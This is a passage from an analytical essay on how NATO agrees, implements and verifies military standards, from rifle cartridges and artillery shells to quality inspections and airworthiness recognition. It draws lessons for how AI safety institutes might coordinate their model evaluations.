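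NATO treats abstaining and blocking separately. A country that has no use for a standard, or cannot afford it, can abstain and let the others adopt it. This was already the practice in the 1990s, when NATO (1997) wrote in its logistics handbook that several members, "not necessarily all", had to accept a proposed standard. The Network could do the same. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom might agree to accept one another's cyber scores without waiting for the United States, as long as the United States did not object.

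Urgent standards can go through a fast track. The committee sets a short deadline, and the office issues the standard if nobody has objected by then, even if few members have ratified it. The committee must review the standard within two years and may cancel it if it still lacks support. Members keep their veto on the fast track, because AAP-03 explicitly rules out using exceptional circumstances to override consensus.

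### What members owe after they ratify

Implementation, the sixth phase, is up to each state. The Czech Republic, for example, can turn a STANAG into a law, a technical standard, a defence standard or an internal regulation, according to the Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in the Ministry of Defence of the Czech Republic*. If members need to switch on the same day, as they might for a new radio procedure, the STANAG can set a common effective date.

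Members must report their progress through an online tool. They enter the national document that puts the standard into effect, any reservations, and the intended and actual dates of implementation for the army, navy and air force separately. AAP-03 also suggests questions for members to consider. Has anyone tested or certified the equipment against the standard? Do the forces follow it only on multinational operations? These questions are optional, and the reporting procedure does not include an outside inspector to confirm the answers. (Allied armed forces do have arrangements for accepting one another's inspections of equipment, but those are separate.)

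Under AAP-03, members "shall" implement standards in accordance with their replies, which state what they intend to do. But a member may change its reply at any time, and must update it if it finds it cannot do what it promised. In practice, a member is therefore bound by its latest reply.

The seventh phase is review, which must take place at least every five years. The normal cycle was three years until NATO lengthened it in 2018. The working group looks at reservations, comments and lessons from operations, and may recommend keeping, changing, replacing or cancelling the document. Some standards last a long time, and Úř OSK SOJ recorded the cancellation of STANAGs on tactical fax machines and teleprinters only in October 2024.

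A five-year cycle would be far too slow for a standard that named particular AI tasks or tools, and several generations of models would come out even within the fast track's two years. A standard for reporting a test might last that long. NATO lets a committee approve minor amendments itself and requires new ratification only for major ones. A similar rule would let the Network replace a set of tasks that is no longer useful without asking ten governments to agree again.

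### Making agreement easier

Members are more likely to accept a standard that requires little of them. NATO tries to standardize only as much as necessary, and distinguishes three levels of standardization. Compatibility means products or procedures work together without causing unacceptable problems, as when one country's fuel hose fits another's aircraft. Interchangeability means one product or procedure can replace another. Commonality means members use the same equipment, procedures or doctrine.

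In the invented case of countries A and B, compatibility would mean that B's staff can read A's report and understand how A ran the test. Interchangeability would mean that B can use A's score of 18 in place of one from its own institute. Commonality would mean that both institutes run the same 50 tasks with the same tools. Deni and colleagues point out that a high level of interoperability can be unnecessary or even undesirable. If the two institutes ran identical tests, B would lose its independent second opinion.

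NATO also has a weaker instrument, the standardization recommendation or STANREC. The 2022 directive reserves it for standards on equipment and supplies that do not affect interoperability but are useful for cooperation. A STANREC does not commit members to follow it, although an objection can still stop NATO from issuing one. If members later find they need the standard to work together, they can convert the STANREC into a STANAG. The Network's first guidance document resembles a STANREC because it offers good practice without a commitment to follow it. NATO's experience suggests the document could be a first step towards an agreement, but members would have to ratify the stronger version separately.

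Much of the content of NATO standards comes from outside the alliance. Under AAP-03, committees are to use suitable civilian standards wherever they exist. The Czech Ministry of Defence gives the order of preference as international standards, such as those from ISO, then regional, national and commercial ones. Using civilian standards saves work, and members whose industries already follow them have less to change. AI safety institutes could likewise adopt existing standards for describing software or recording security flaws, and focus their own work on elicitation and other matters that those standards do not cover.

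Finally, NATO keeps secrets out of the main text where it can. AAP-03 requires the lowest classification that will protect the information, and tells drafters to put classified details in a supplement. The main document might be marked NATO Restricted, a low classification, while its supplement is marked NATO Confidential. NATO can also issue an extract with no marking for countries outside the alliance.

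AI safety institutes could divide the record of a cyber test in the same way, publishing the method, the marking rules and the report format, and putting the tasks and successful attacks in a supplement for trusted partners. Partners without the supplement could not fully check the result, so this would reduce the disagreement about secrecy but not end it.

### How much members carry out

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of ratified standards that NATO members have put into practice. NATO's database holds members' ratification replies and implementation reports, but members that ratify a standard are stating only that they intend to implement it, and the implementation reports are self-reported.

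The most specific public figures come from slides that Trabucchi (2020) addressed to the members' military representatives. For each of 11 publications, mostly on joint doctrine, between 5 and 14 of NATO's roughly 30 members had filed implementation reports. They had filed 105 reports in total, about a third of the number if every member had reported on every publication. NATO issued the publication with the most reports, on deploying forces, in 2008, but half the members had still not reported on it.

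These numbers show only what members reported. A member may follow a doctrine without reporting it, or report that it has changed a manual that its soldiers do not read. Some members had no reason to report. The publication with only five reports dealt with oceanographic support, which matters little to a landlocked country. Two publications had appeared only in 2018, so members had had less time to act on them. Even so, many members had apparently neglected their duty to report, which costs far less than buying new radios. Attendance was also poor at the military boards that oversee standards. Depending on the board, between 4 and 11 members missed more than half of the 2018 meetings.

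NATO would find it hard to fill the gap from its other records. Deni and colleagues, who took part in a NATO research project on the subject, conclude that after decades of work the allies still cannot fully measure how well their forces operate together. Exercises produce large amounts of data in formats that analysts cannot easily compare. NATO's database of lessons has several hundred entries marked as relevant to interoperability, but no structured way to extract and use them. The British Army developed and tested a tool for assessing interoperability with its partners, then stopped for lack of resources. The US Army has a more mature tool, but the United States controls it and can change the questions. People may also behave differently when they know they are being assessed, and countries may resist a score that makes them look bad.

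One proposal is for NATO to agree on a common data format and let each country use its own tool. NATO's experience suggests that the Paris signatories should settle their own format early, because years of results are hard to compare if institutes recorded them in different ways.

Other evidence shows that important gaps remain. Military Times' *US, Europe fly the same jets but can't always fix each other's* (2025) describes a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. European countries fly nearly 600 F-16 fighters, but these come in about six production versions and may differ in their engines, oxygen systems and controls. Some countries service them with American standard equipment, while others have developed their own, which may be only partly compatible. In Carberry's *Ukraine War Exposing NATO Interoperability Gaps*, the British vice admiral Guy Robinson, a senior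 NATO officer, says the alliance had communicated its standards clearly enough. Yet Western aid to Ukraine showed that the members' systems worked together less well than the members had expected.

A gap is not always a broken promise, because a country may never have ratified the relevant standard or may have declared a reservation. Deni and colleagues also note that implementing standards is not always enough to make forces interoperable. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that members often fail to report. NATO required them in writing to do so and gave them a standard form and an online tool, yet in 2020 it still had only about a third of the possible reports on these publications. The Paris signatories cannot assume that their institutes will report more reliably.

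### Why refuelling worked

NATO's examples of its standards in use include fuel connections at airfields and equipment for air-to-air refuelling. On 9 June 2026 the Czech Republic implemented the seventh edition of one such agreement, STANAG 3105, through a national defence standard that specifies the dimensions of the connections. The same document implements a separate STANAG on aircraft fuel caps.

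Allied air forces depend on such details. Since 2004, members have taken turns sending fighters to guard the airspace of the Baltic states, usually for four months at a time. The visiting aircraft fly from bases in Lithuania and Estonia, and the rotation would be very hard to run if they could not refuel there.

Several things probably helped the refuelling standards last. A ground crew finds out within seconds whether a hose fits, and a country that ignores the standard cannot refuel its own aircraft abroad. The standard also leaves governments free to choose their aircraft and manufacturers, whereas a common ammunition cartridge can determine whose factories get the orders.

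The success has limits. Deni and colleagues report that people working on logistics often name the use of common fuels as one of the significant and lasting difficulties. A hose that fits does not help much if it carries the wrong fuel, so a standard can work in one part of a supply chain while problems continue in the next.

AI evaluations don't reveal a mismatch immediately, as a refueling hose does. If A and B set up their cyber tests differently, both tests still produce a score, and officials may compare the scores for months before anyone discovers that they measure different things. An institute that reports badly also suffers less than an air force that cannot refuel, because much of the harm falls on the partner that relied on the report. Voluntary standards would therefore need another way to expose mistakes.

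### Pressure without legal force

NATO mainly addresses the problem by using standards in work that members already care about. Every few years the allies agree on capability targets, which describe what each country's forces should be able to do. Some targets depend on particular STANAGs, which then get priority. Myriounis gives the example of a system that aircraft and ships use to identify one another as friendly. NATO listed the latest version as a major capability requirement in 2017, and the matching standard became part of planning from the start. A Greek official asking for money can then point to a target that Greece has accepted, which is a stronger argument than a committee's technical document.

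NATO uses the same method with countries outside the alliance. Interfax-Ukraine's *Since early 2024, Defense Ministry adopts over 50 military standards* (2024) reports that NATO's partnership goals for Ukraine included introducing 219 alliance standards, and that Ukraine had adopted more than 50 military standards since the start of that year, some of them NATO's. But a country at war that depends on Western equipment has unusually strong reasons to comply, so its progress is weak evidence of how well a member at peace would comply.

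Members use the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise to test whether their command systems can exchange information. NATO also uses its standards to evaluate units, and in 2022 it needed them to certify units for the NATO Response Force, a multinational force at high readiness. A government that wants its battalion in such a force therefore has a reason to implement the standards, even though no court could make it do so.

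It is uncertain how well this works. In 2020 Trabucchi was still recommending that members make using NATO standards a central aim of their exercises, which suggests that many had not done so. According to Deni and colleagues, NATO's military headquarters writes an annual report that identifies shortfalls but does not prescribe fixes. A 2017 opinion article in Defense One proposed putting compliance at the top of the grading sheet in evaluations and publishing a red, yellow and green chart so that NATO's leaders could press the worst offenders. In 2025 CEPA observed that allies agree that standards are important but "differ in implementation", and proposed giving NATO's Strategic Commands more power to secure compliance.

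The Network's joint tests could serve the same purpose as NATO's exercises, since they let institutes discover differences before anyone has to rely on a result. But the Network has no counterpart to NATO's defence planning, so an institute can neglect a common method without missing a target that its government has accepted, and without its minister having to explain the failure to allies who had counted on the work.

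## National interests against common standards for rifle cartridges and artillery shells

Adopting a common rifle cartridge can cost a NATO member much more than adopting a common refuelling connection, because it may have to refit its factories, replace its stocks and buy new rifles. Members were already arguing about this in 1951, and the most powerful of them had the most to lose from a change.

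### The British .280 and the American 7.62 mm round

In 1947 a panel of British experts chose a 0.280-inch (7.1 mm) bullet for a new rifle cartridge. *How Churchill Paved the Way for NATO's Standard Ammunition* (Moss, 2016) reports that the cartridge had about half the recoil of Britain's existing round. Britain designed a short rifle, the EM-2, to fire it. The US Army wanted more power at long range. Its T65 cartridge, with a 0.30-inch (7.62 mm) bullet, had 40 per cent more muzzle energy than the .280, and too much recoil for soldiers to control in automatic fire.

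Trials in 1950 gave each side evidence for its cartridge. The .280 kept its speed better in flight, while the T65 had better range and long-range accuracy. In April 1951 Britain's Labour government announced that it would adopt the EM-2 anyway. Canada worried that Britain would be alone in using its new round. The defence ministers of Britain, Canada, France and the United States met in Washington that August.

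Accounts of what followed differ. Winston Churchill told Parliament in February 1954 that, after trials in September 1951, the United States and France voted for the American round and Canada thought it met all requirements. Emanuel Shinwell, who had attended as Labour's defence minister, replied that France had no opinion, and that Canada did not mind which round won as long as Canada could manufacture it. Both accounts are in Hansard (1954), the record of parliamentary debates. Neither man was neutral, because each was defending his own decision.

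Churchill returned to office in October 1951 and stopped Britain's plan to adopt the .280 without its allies. He fired both rounds that November and disliked the American one's recoil. He told the EM-2's supporters that he did not dispute their technical conclusions, but he wanted the Western allies to have a common pool of weapons.

On 7 January 1952 Churchill discussed the rifle with President Truman. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of the Second Formal Meeting* (1952) record the US Army secretary, Frank Pace, saying that the experts had explored every technical problem and had "no way of arriving at a decision in the technical field". He added that the United States was making large numbers of rifles and machine guns in its existing calibre, and that a change would mean a tremendous investment in new tooling. The Army might also be criticised, he said, if it chose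 a rifle with a lower muzzle velocity than the Russian one.

Field Marshal Sir William Slim was reluctant to base Britain's weapons on the American T65 cartridge. He thought the Americans would probably develop a better round within ten to fifteen years, leaving British weapons obsolete. The British and American leaders agreed to keep their countries' existing rifles for the time being.

Britain, Canada and Belgium then tried a compromise, a modified .280 round with the same case and overall length as the American one, as Churchill explained in Hansard (1953). A rifle built for either round would need only a new barrel to fire the other. This made the choice of calibre easier to postpone, but NATO still had to choose, and in 1953 it settled on 7.62 mm. Churchill defended the result by arguing that when rifles are closely matched, "it is wiser to keep company with the largest possible number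 of allies".

The allies had less success standardizing the rifle itself. Britain chose the Belgian FN FAL over the EM-2, partly because Churchill thought more NATO countries would adopt it, as he said in Hansard in January 1954. Canada and many European countries adopted it, but the United States chose its own M14. Woodrow Wyatt, a Labour member of Parliament, had warned that the Americans had never taken a foreign-made weapon into their army. British factories made the rifle from drawings in inches, while Belgium used metric ones. When Wyatt objected that some parts would not be interchangeable, the minister Selwyn Lloyd replied in Hansard's *New Rifle* that the aim had always been standardization with Canada and the Commonwealth.

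Wyatt's better argument was that allies could share a cartridge without sharing a rifle. NATO's early record fits this. In 1958 it had about 400 standardization agreements, but a British minister could name only two kinds of weapon item among them: a rocket launcher with its ammunition, and the small-arms round (Hansard (1958)). Most of the rest covered components, supplies or procedures.

### The United States changes calibre

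Slim's forecast came true twelve years later. The US Army's chief of staff had rejected the AR-15, a light rifle firing a 5.56 mm round, in favour of the M14. In 1962 Colt, which made the AR-15, took the rifle to the Pentagon's research agency, which bought 1,000 for trials with combat troops in Southeast Asia, according to DARPA's *M16 Rifle*. The United States adopted the rifle as the M16 in 1964, but NATO did not standardize a 5.56 mm round until 1980.

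This was partly a failure of cooperation, but the Americans also had a military reason to change. Moss writes that they had come to see the M14 as overpowered. British designers had held a similar view of the rifle's cartridge in 1951. Staying with the NATO round would have left American soldiers with a rifle their own army no longer thought suitable. But Britain had given up its preferred cartridge to match the American one, and now had to decide whether to change again.

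NATO decided in 1970 to look for a common rifle and a second rifle calibre, and ran trials from 1977 to 1980. *Military identities, conventional capability and the politics of NATO standardisation* (Ford and Gould, 2019) describes three governments that each wanted the others to adopt its design. The United States had the 5.56 mm round it had used in Vietnam. West Germany was developing a 4.7 mm round without a metal case, and a rifle that would cut the weight a soldier carried by as much as 20 per cent. Britain had a 4.85 mm round. None would compromise on its priorities, which often concerned range and lethality.

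The trials found the best round to be the SS109 from a fourth country, Belgium, according to *Weapons & Sensors*, a 2009 presentation by Arvidsson, the chairman of a NATO working group on soldiers' weapons. The SS109 was also a 5.56 mm round, so the United States kept its calibre even though its bullet lost. In October 1980 NATO's armaments directors agreed to standardize on 5.56 mm, and STANAG 4172 specified the Belgian round, according to The Armourer's Bench's *Heckler & Koch G41*.

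The trials produced no agreement on a rifle, and some of the candidates were still prototypes. Ford and Gould argue that standardization was a way for one member to impose its preferences on the rest. The choice of calibre supports their argument better than the choice of bullet, where a company from a small member beat all three of the largest contenders.

The standard also let governments accept the common cartridge and still have it made at home. By 2009, twelve countries had sponsored 17 approved designs of the 5.56 mm round. A common rifle would have forced most members to give up their own rifles. Zhou (2016), in *NATO Infantry Weapons Standardization*, found that members had agreed only on calibres and had no plans for a common rifle.

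The US Army is now changing its rifle cartridge again. In 2022 it decided to buy rifles that fire a new 6.8 mm round. In October 2025 it was still issuing the first of them, the M7, while developers worked on a carbine version (South, 2025, *Next Generation Squad Weapon continues fielding, seeing upgrades*). A year later the Army announced that the M8, a shorter and lighter carbine, would begin replacing the M7 in December 2026 (Seck, 2026, *It's official*).

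The allies have not adopted the 6.8 mm round as a common calibre. In January 2026, European Security & Defence's *The NATO ammunition interchangeability challenge in the land domain* gave 5.56, 7.62, 9 and 12.7 mm as examples of NATO's common infantry calibres. American 6.8 mm rifles cannot fire an ally's 5.56 mm cartridges. Any ally that wants to match the new American rifles has to consider Slim's question again, and the United States has changed its mind twice before.

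### A magazine that spread without ratification

While NATO was choosing its 5.56 mm round, a draft agreement, STANAG 4179, proposed the M16's 30-round magazine as the common standard. The Armourer's Bench reports that members never ratified the agreement but the magazine became the de facto standard. Arvidsson noted in 2009 that people often spoke of a "NATO magazine" although no such thing existed.

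Nobody seems to have studied why the magazine design spread, but the likely reasons are practical. American forces already had large numbers of the magazines, so customers who bought a compatible rifle had a ready supply. Designers had to match only one part of the rifle and were free to design the rest. Governments could adopt the magazine when they next bought rifles, so they did not have to scrap anything.

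But without an agreed drawing, two makers can copy the same magazine slightly differently. NATO later dealt with a similar problem in the rail that holds sights and lights on a rifle. Its 2009 standard stayed compatible with an American rail already in use, but added missing measurements and roughly halved the permitted deviation from straightness.

AI safety institutes could do something similar with a report format or a program for marking answers. One institute would release it, others would use it because it saved them work, and the Network would later define more precisely the parts that had produced different results. This would work less well for choosing which dangers to test, because adopting another institute's tool also means adopting some of its priorities.

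### Why a shell that fits may not be interchangeable

A rifle cartridge comes in one piece, but a 155 mm artillery round has four main parts: the projectile, the fuze that sets it off, the propellant charges that drive it out of the gun, and the primer that ignites them. Crews may have to combine parts from several countries in a gun made in another.

The diameter determines only whether the shell fits the barrel. The propellant burns in a chamber behind the shell, and guns with the same bore can have chambers of different volumes. The same charge produces a higher pressure in a smaller chamber, so a charge that is safe in one gun may be too strong for another.

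The shell also has to withstand the charge. In Modern War Institute's *Guns and Ammo*, Eric Johnson, an American artillery officer who advised on Ukrainian operations in 2024 and 2025, gives the example of the M107, a shell the United States first approved in 1958. A newer American propellant comes in packs of five charges, but crews can safely fire an M107 with no more than four. The shell and the charges each comply with their standards, and the danger arises only when a crew fires the shell with all five charges.

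A fuze and the device that programs it can be incompatible even when both follow the same standard. Ukrainian crews found that their American electronic programming devices could not set fuzes from another NATO country. Both products complied with STANAG 4369, which covers the signals and message formats, but the devices' software did not include that type of fuze. The manufacturer would have had to update the software.

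A crew then needs a firing table, which shows how to aim a particular combination at a given distance. The table depends on the weight of the shell and fuze, the strength of the propellant, the wear on the barrel and other details. Without a suitable table, the first shots will probably miss, and correcting the aim uses up shells and gives the enemy time to move.

Finally, a national authority has to approve the combination for use. Countries normally test only the combinations they buy. Osman Tasman, the former secretary of NATO's army armaments group, reports in his European Security & Defence article that a NATO staff study of just five producing countries found more than 60,000 theoretical combinations. Ten guns, 20 shells, 15 fuzes and 20 charges would be enough to give 60,000 (10 × 20 × 15 × 20). Many of the theoretical combinations make no practical sense, but many others would have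 to be tested to find out whether they work.

Members report their results to AOP-29, a NATO publication that compiles national findings but does not certify anything. Each country decides how to use the information. Many repeat the tests even when another member has reported that a combination works, because of their own regulations and the lack of mutual recognition. According to Tasman, the version in use when he wrote had no data on systems fielded after the mid-1990s.

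### The Joint Ballistics Memorandum and the war in Ukraine

Five of NATO's main artillery producers had tried to reduce these problems. In 2009 France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Joint Ballistics Memorandum of Understanding, which was meant to "maximize the potential for the achievement of Interchangeability" of their 155 mm guns and ammunition. A US State Department list, *UK Coop Program*, gives the memorandum's term as 18 December 2009 to 17 December 2034.

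Guns and shells that meet the same technical limits are more likely to work together, but someone still has to test the combination, write the firing table and approve it. Finabel (2024), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, described all types of 155 mm shell as standardized under the memorandum. Johnson is more cautious. He considers the parts physically compatible if crews use approved combinations, but says that guns and ammunition are truly interoperable only when a crew can hit its target with the first round.

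The memorandum has had some commercial effect. The European manufacturer KNDS advertises one of its shells as compatible with every gun that complies with the memorandum, including the K9 from South Korea, which did not sign it (KNDS's *Ammunition 2026 2027*). The catalogue is weak evidence that the shell performs as promised, but it does suggest that customers value compliance.

The standards were drafted for emergencies in which one ally borrowed another's ammunition. Ukraine's army placed far greater demands on them, using 17 types of 155 mm howitzer and nearly 50 models of high-explosive shell. Gunners sent photographs of parts to NATO and national headquarters and asked which ones they could fire together. Sometimes a country had tested the combination, sometimes experts could make an approximate judgement, and sometimes nobody could answer. Unsafe combinations damaged equipment and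 killed crew members.

Ukrainian forces filled part of the gap by drawing up a table of combinations known to be compatible. Their fire-control software can also estimate a firing table from two or three test shots at maximum range. The estimate is better than no data, but it is most accurate under the conditions of those shots, since wind, temperature and barrel wear all affect where a shell lands.

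### Why members kept their own versions

In 2023 Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of NATO's Military Committee, blamed the incompatibility of allied artillery shells on countries protecting their arms makers. He told the Reuters journalist Sabine Siebold that these companies behaved like printer companies, which earn their money from ink. A company whose gun accepts only its own shells can keep selling those shells for as long as the gun is in service.

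Bauer also said that 14 members had reserved the right to deviate from the 155 mm standard, and that there were therefore 14 different types of ammunition. He appears to be the only original source for the number of members, although he was well placed to know it, and Euromaidan Press (2024) repeated it in an account of a later Reuters report. Fourteen reservations do not imply 14 types of ammunition, because several countries may have made the same reservation, and a country can reserve a right without using it.

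Tasman describes how the protection works. Contracts for a gun's guarantee and maintenance often allow only certain types and brands of ammunition. Companies may own the technical data for their shells and do not want to give it to competitors. A government that wants to use another country's shells may therefore need permission from its supplier as well as its own safety authority.

Bauer thought the problem had grown worse after the Cold War, when there was less money and governments protected their own firms. He said the price of a shell had risen from €2,000 before Russia's invasion to €8,000. Much of that increase probably came from the sudden rise in demand, and his figures do not show how much a single standard would have saved.

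Countries also deviate from common standards for reasons other than protecting a manufacturer. National laws may ban a material in a primer on environmental grounds, and a replacement can change how the round performs. Members cancelled their old standards for 105 and 120 mm tank guns more than a decade ago because the standards were obsolete and, in some countries' view, obstructed innovation. A country with a better shell has a fair reason to adopt it without waiting for the others.

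### What members have changed since 2023

At their Vilnius summit in July 2023, NATO's leaders promised "transparent compliance with NATO standards", European Security & Defence reported. That November, NATO Review's *Turning standard ammunition into sharable ammunition* (2023) explained that multinational battlegroups needed more than ammunition verified as technically interchangeable. Their governments also had to reflect that interchangeability in national policies, so that troops could legally and safely draw on a common stockpile. A year after Vilnius, an unnamed NATO official still described standardization as "good on paper but not so good in the field", and in October 2024 NATO planned another push, starting with ammunition (Deccan Herald's *NATO to make fresh push for common arms standards*).

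Since then, NATO experts have sped up the testing of common combinations and are collecting data from Ukraine for a digital version of AOP-29. NATO is also developing an Ammunition Recognition Program to reduce repeated national certification. On 7 July 2026, nine members agreed to develop a prototype of a generic 155 mm round, which is supposed to lead to fully interchangeable ammunition. The nine are Canada, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Norway, Slovakia, Sweden and Türkiye (NATO, 2026).

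None of the five countries that signed the 2009 memorandum is on that list. The nine can make progress without them, and if several armies buy a round, others may adopt it later, as happened with the M16 magazine. But a generic round would be of limited use in a large war if the biggest producers kept making something else. So far, the nine have agreed only to develop a prototype.

### Which of these problems AI safety institutes would share

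The closest counterpart in AI evaluation is a standard that specifies too little. If it leaves the prompts, tools or settings open, two institutes can both comply and still get different scores, much as a compliant shell and a compliant charge can be incompatible. A test program might fail to parse the format of a new model's tool calls and record a failure unrelated to the model's ability. Institutes can test more easily than artillery testers, since they can automate many of their runs and do not need a firing range. They could publish the combinations they have tried and keep the list up to date, which NATO failed to do with AOP-29.

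Britain and the United States could not settle their dispute with more trials because their doctrines required different things from a rifle. Similarly, institutes with different remits will not settle their priorities by testing more models. Their disagreement is easier to resolve, however, because an army needs one main rifle round, while institutes can test the same model for cyber risks and for fairness and report two scores.

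The industrial problem applies only partly to AI safety evaluations. An institute can change its test method without refitting a factory, and it does not depend on selling tests for income. But a common test method would not stop developers from protecting trade secrets or governments from favouring particular companies.

The United States could also change its evaluation methods after its allies had adopted them, as it changed its rifle calibre. The allies could then no longer compare new American results with old ones, but they would not be left with millions of unsuitable weapons, and they could run the old and new tests side by side for a while. In one respect they would be more dependent on the United States than they were in 1953, because an allied institute cannot make its own copy of an American company's model, whereas European factories could make the American cartridge once NATO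 had agreed on it.

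## How allied armed forces accept one another's inspections

Allied armed forces rely on one another's inspections for weapons contracts, rifle ammunition and aircraft. Governments that insist on retesting an ally's artillery shells will still let that ally's inspectors oversee the factory that builds their own armoured vehicles. AI safety institutes are considering something closer to relying on each other's inspections than to adopting a common standard.

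### Asking the supplier's government to inspect

Suppose Norway orders armoured vehicles from a factory in Spain. A badly hardened axle can look the same as a good one, so the Norwegian army might not discover the fault until the axle broke. Norway could keep its own inspectors in Spain for the length of the contract. Under STANAG 4107, it can ask the Spanish defence ministry to carry out the inspections instead.

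Allied armed forces accept one another's inspections under a NATO arrangement called mutual government quality assurance. The rules are in two Allied Quality Assurance Publications, AQAP-4107 and AQAP-2070, which NATO revised in June 2025. Ukraine has adopted both as national military standards. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Mutual Acceptance of Government Quality Assurance* (2025) reproduces AQAP-4107, and its *NATO Mutual Government Quality Assurance (GQA) Process* (2025) reproduces AQAP-2070. By March 2025, 28 of NATO's 32 members had named an office to receive requests.

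Under AQAP-4107, a buyer such as Norway can request an inspection only when it cannot satisfactorily verify quality after delivery and when inspection at the source is essential to reduce an identified risk. The contract must also include NATO's quality requirements, which oblige the supplier to show the inspector all relevant documents.

Norway first writes down what might go wrong and, if it can, why. Here the risk is a defective axle, perhaps caused by poor heat treatment. Norway then scores the risk by multiplying its impact by its likelihood. It can better judge how much a broken axle would matter to its army, but the Spanish inspectors know more about how often the factory makes mistakes. AQAP-2070 does not require the two governments to agree on the risks. If Norway knows nothing about the factory, it can give that as its reason for requesting the inspection.

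Spain should acknowledge Norway's request within five working days and must answer within 20. It can accept all or part of the request, and is supposed to refuse only in exceptional cases. The Spanish inspector then chooses the methods, which Norway may suggest but cannot impose. The inspector might watch the heat treatment, go through the furnace records or examine a sample of axles. If the axles come from a subcontractor in Italy, the inspector can ask the Italian government to inspect there. Spain's task is to find out whether the factory's own quality checks work, without repeating them all.

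When the inspector finds a fault, the factory has to correct it and the inspector checks the correction. Norway can let the inspector take part in decisions about minor departures from the contract, such as a harmless difference in a bracket. Departures likely to affect safety, performance, cost or the delivery date go back to Norway.

At the end, Spain sends Norway a closing report. Norway can also ask for a signed statement. Under AQAP-2070, the signature confirms only that the inspector carried out the planned work. It does not mean that anyone examined each vehicle or that Norway has accepted the delivery, and for an aircraft or ship it would not count as a safety certificate.

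Spain normally pays for this, although it can negotiate a charge if the costs are unusually high. The factory remains responsible for meeting the contract. If an axle breaks later, Norway cannot hold the Spanish government liable, but Spain must help investigate. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute, it goes to their representatives on a NATO working group. National law takes precedence over the procedure.

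Norway therefore accepts Spain's account of what the Spanish inspectors did and found, but still decides whether to take the vehicles. If Spain refuses the request or leaves out one of the risks, Norway can send its own staff, and the Spanish inspectors have the right to accompany them.

Some members have accepted the agreement with exceptions. The US defence procurement rule *246.406 Foreign governments* notes that the United States ratified it with reservations and tells departments to follow the agreement when they ask another member for an inspection.

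The rules do not show how well inspectors do the work. Spain might be lenient towards a Spanish factory, and under the liability rule it would not have to pay for a mistake. But Spain also buys weapons abroad and may need Norway's help with the next contract. AQAP-2070 encourages the two governments to rate each other's requests and reports, so a careless inspecting office should at least get complaints.

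### Testing a rifle cartridge once for the whole alliance

NATO members can rely on two shared regional test centres for rifle and pistol ammunition, one at Pendine in Wales and the other in Independence, Missouri. Britain and the United States each fund and staff the centre in their own country.

In *NATO Small Arms Ammunition Interchangeability via Direct Evidence Testing* (2011), Pellegrino, then head of the American centre, and Kirkman describe how a design gets approval. A member government, not the manufacturer, has to submit the round, after declaring it safe and suitable for its own forces and buying or producing some. The STANAG for each calibre gives the required dimensions and performance. A separate manual specifies how the laboratory should run each test, how many rounds to fire and what counts as a pass.

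The staff measure properties such as accuracy, chamber pressure and resistance to water, then fire the round from weapons that members' armies use. In 2011 there were six such weapons for 5.56 mm ammunition, made in Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States. The staff fire the rounds hot, cold and at ordinary temperatures. Pellegrino and Kirkman consider firing from members' weapons one of the most informative tests, because it proves that one country's cartridge works in another's gun.

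If the design passes, NATO gives it a number and declares it interchangeable. The government that submitted it may then put NATO's interchangeability symbol on the packaging. By May 2011 NATO had qualified 97 designs from 13 members.

A factory can start making a good design badly, so NATO also requires a production test every year. If several manufacturers make the same design, each must provide its own sample. If a sample fails, NATO suspends the approval of everything made since the last successful test. The government concerned must remove the symbol or keep the ammunition away from multinational forces, and a committee decides what to do about the earlier production. Ammunition in storage must pass again after 10, 15 and 20 years.

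National laboratories share the testing with the regional centres. In 2011 ten members had laboratories that NATO had certified for particular calibres after the regional centres' staff inspected them. These laboratories could test stored ammunition and try out a design before its government submitted it. By January 2026, according to European Security & Defence, certified national laboratories could also run the standard tests, and NATO monitored them for continued compliance. The members seem to have built up a small group of trusted laboratories by starting with the two regional centres and checking the others against them.

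NATO ammunition can also carry an older design mark that is easy to misread. Pellegrino and Kirkman warn that it has no official significance. A cartridge with this mark should fit the chamber, but the mark does not guarantee a fit and is not a reliable sign of performance or safety.

The interchangeability symbol is a certificate that other members can rely on without repeating the tests. NATO's procurement agency buys standard small-arms ammunition only in qualified designs, and in 2011 many governments had the same policy. Each government still decides what to buy and what its soldiers may fire, and it can skip NATO's tests for ammunition it does not plan to share, such as training rounds.

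Soldiers might not use an approval even when their government has accepted it. In February and March 2023, NATO's Standardization Office and a team from the US Army War College surveyed three of the alliance's eight multinational battlegroups about sharing ammunition of all kinds. They found that the main obstacles were procedural, Nielsen reports in a *NATO Review* article. National policy often required a long requalification even when a round met the NATO standard. Some soldiers wrongly thought that swapping ammunition broke their country's rules. People at higher levels expected the restrictions to disappear in wartime, but they were wrong in almost every case.

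The small-arms system has been hard to extend to artillery. European Security & Defence gives cost as the main reason, followed by two technical problems. Open-air tests are difficult to repeat exactly, and experts have trouble choosing one gun as the reference for all the others. Members therefore still certify large shells separately.

### Recognising another country's aviation authority

National rules are particularly strict about anything an aircraft carries or fires, because a military aviation authority has to be satisfied that the aircraft is airworthy, or safe to fly. Several European countries often fly the same type of aircraft, and unless their authorities accepted one another's inspections in some form, each would have to examine the same design from scratch.

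Britain proposed harmonising these arrangements across Europe, according to Aerospace's *Harmonising Military Airworthiness* (2015). On 10 November 2008, the 26 countries then in the European Defence Agency, an EU body, set up a forum of their military airworthiness authorities. A later agency document on the requirements lists the seven steps of the forum's plan. The plan began with common rules and certification processes, mutual recognition was sixth, and a joint European military airworthiness organisation was last.

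The forum wrote a set of European Military Airworthiness Requirements, which each country puts into its own rules. This can take a long time. Belgium issued the first edition of its national version in February 2012. It issued another in September 2022 so that the text could become an annex to a ministerial decree, according to the revision history in Belgian Defence's *BMAR 21* (2022).

Two authorities can apply the same rules very differently, so recognition requires a separate examination. The European Defence Agency's *EMAD R* (2025) sets out the procedure. An authority answers a long set of questions, built around safety goals, in four parts that cover the authority itself, its inspections, its oversight of production and its certification of aircraft. The Italian Ministry of Defence (2024) has a similar national procedure. The examiners report their findings, the authority can then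 receive a recognition certificate, and an implementing arrangement covers how the two countries will use it.

Countries can start by recognising only part of one another's work. In 2015 the military authorities of Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain set out to recognise one another by the end of January 2016, probably the first time a group had tried to do this simultaneously. They wanted to use each other's certification work, so they covered only two of the four parts, the compulsory one on the authority itself and the optional one on certifying aircraft. An authority that passed would not have been recognised for its oversight of factories.

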